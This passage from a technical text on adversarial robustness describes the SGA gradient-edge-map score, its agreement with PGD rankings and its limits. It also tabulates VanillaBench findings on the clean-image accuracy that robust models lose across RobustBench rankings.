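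1. Take about ten unlabelled public pictures, such as faces or landscapes, and use the model's own prediction as the label for each.
2. Compute one input gradient per picture and keep only the signs of its entries.
3. Draw an edge map of the picture and another of the gradient.
4. Measure how well the two maps match, and average over the pictures.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, including image classifiers and models that combine vision and language. Without any information about the models' robustness, SGA ranked 83.7% of model pairs in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On the classification models, SGA averaged about 87% and CLEVER 81%. SGA scored 14 ImageNet networks in 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one of them.

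Agreement with PGD is a limited test, because PGD can be wrong about a defence. All but three of the 38 models used adversarial training, so the results provide little evidence about defences that mask gradients. If a network had no usable gradient, SGA's result would depend on how it compares the edge maps. A zero gradient gives a blank edge map. The Dice coefficient, one of the available measures, counts only shared edges and would give this map a score of zero. SSIM, another measure, also counts areas that are blank in both maps, so a network with no gradient might score quite well. A designer might also be able to train a network to have picture-like gradients without making it robust.

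SGA's errors are also large enough to matter when choosing a model. Among seven vision-language classifiers, the one that ranked first under PGD usually ranked fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first screening step before attacks or certification, which is a reasonable use for a score that takes seconds to compute.

### What robustness costs on unaltered images

The left end of a robustness curve is accuracy without any attack, and robust networks usually start lower than ordinary ones. Defence papers report this accuracy but rarely compare it with that of an ordinary network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made the comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. The last three columns give the average shortfall in percentage points:

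| Ranking | Robust models | Average accuracy without attack | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may have a better architecture or more training data. The last column is the fairest comparison, but it covers only 90 models, ten of them for CIFAR-100. For 94 others, Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture. The ordinary models' accuracies also come from published results with different training methods, so even the exact matches do not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training.

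The most robust models do not lose the most accuracy on clean images. The ten leading CIFAR-10 models in L∞ were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, about half the average shortfall for all 98 models. The leaders also lost less than average in the other three rankings. This may be because larger networks and more training data can improve accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

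An undefended network's curve starts higher but usually falls to zero well before the standard budget, so it crosses a robust network's curve at a very small ε. Below that crossing the robust network is less accurate than the undefended one, and robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure by how much. A defence paper could show this loss by adding a row to its results table for the same architecture with ordinary training.
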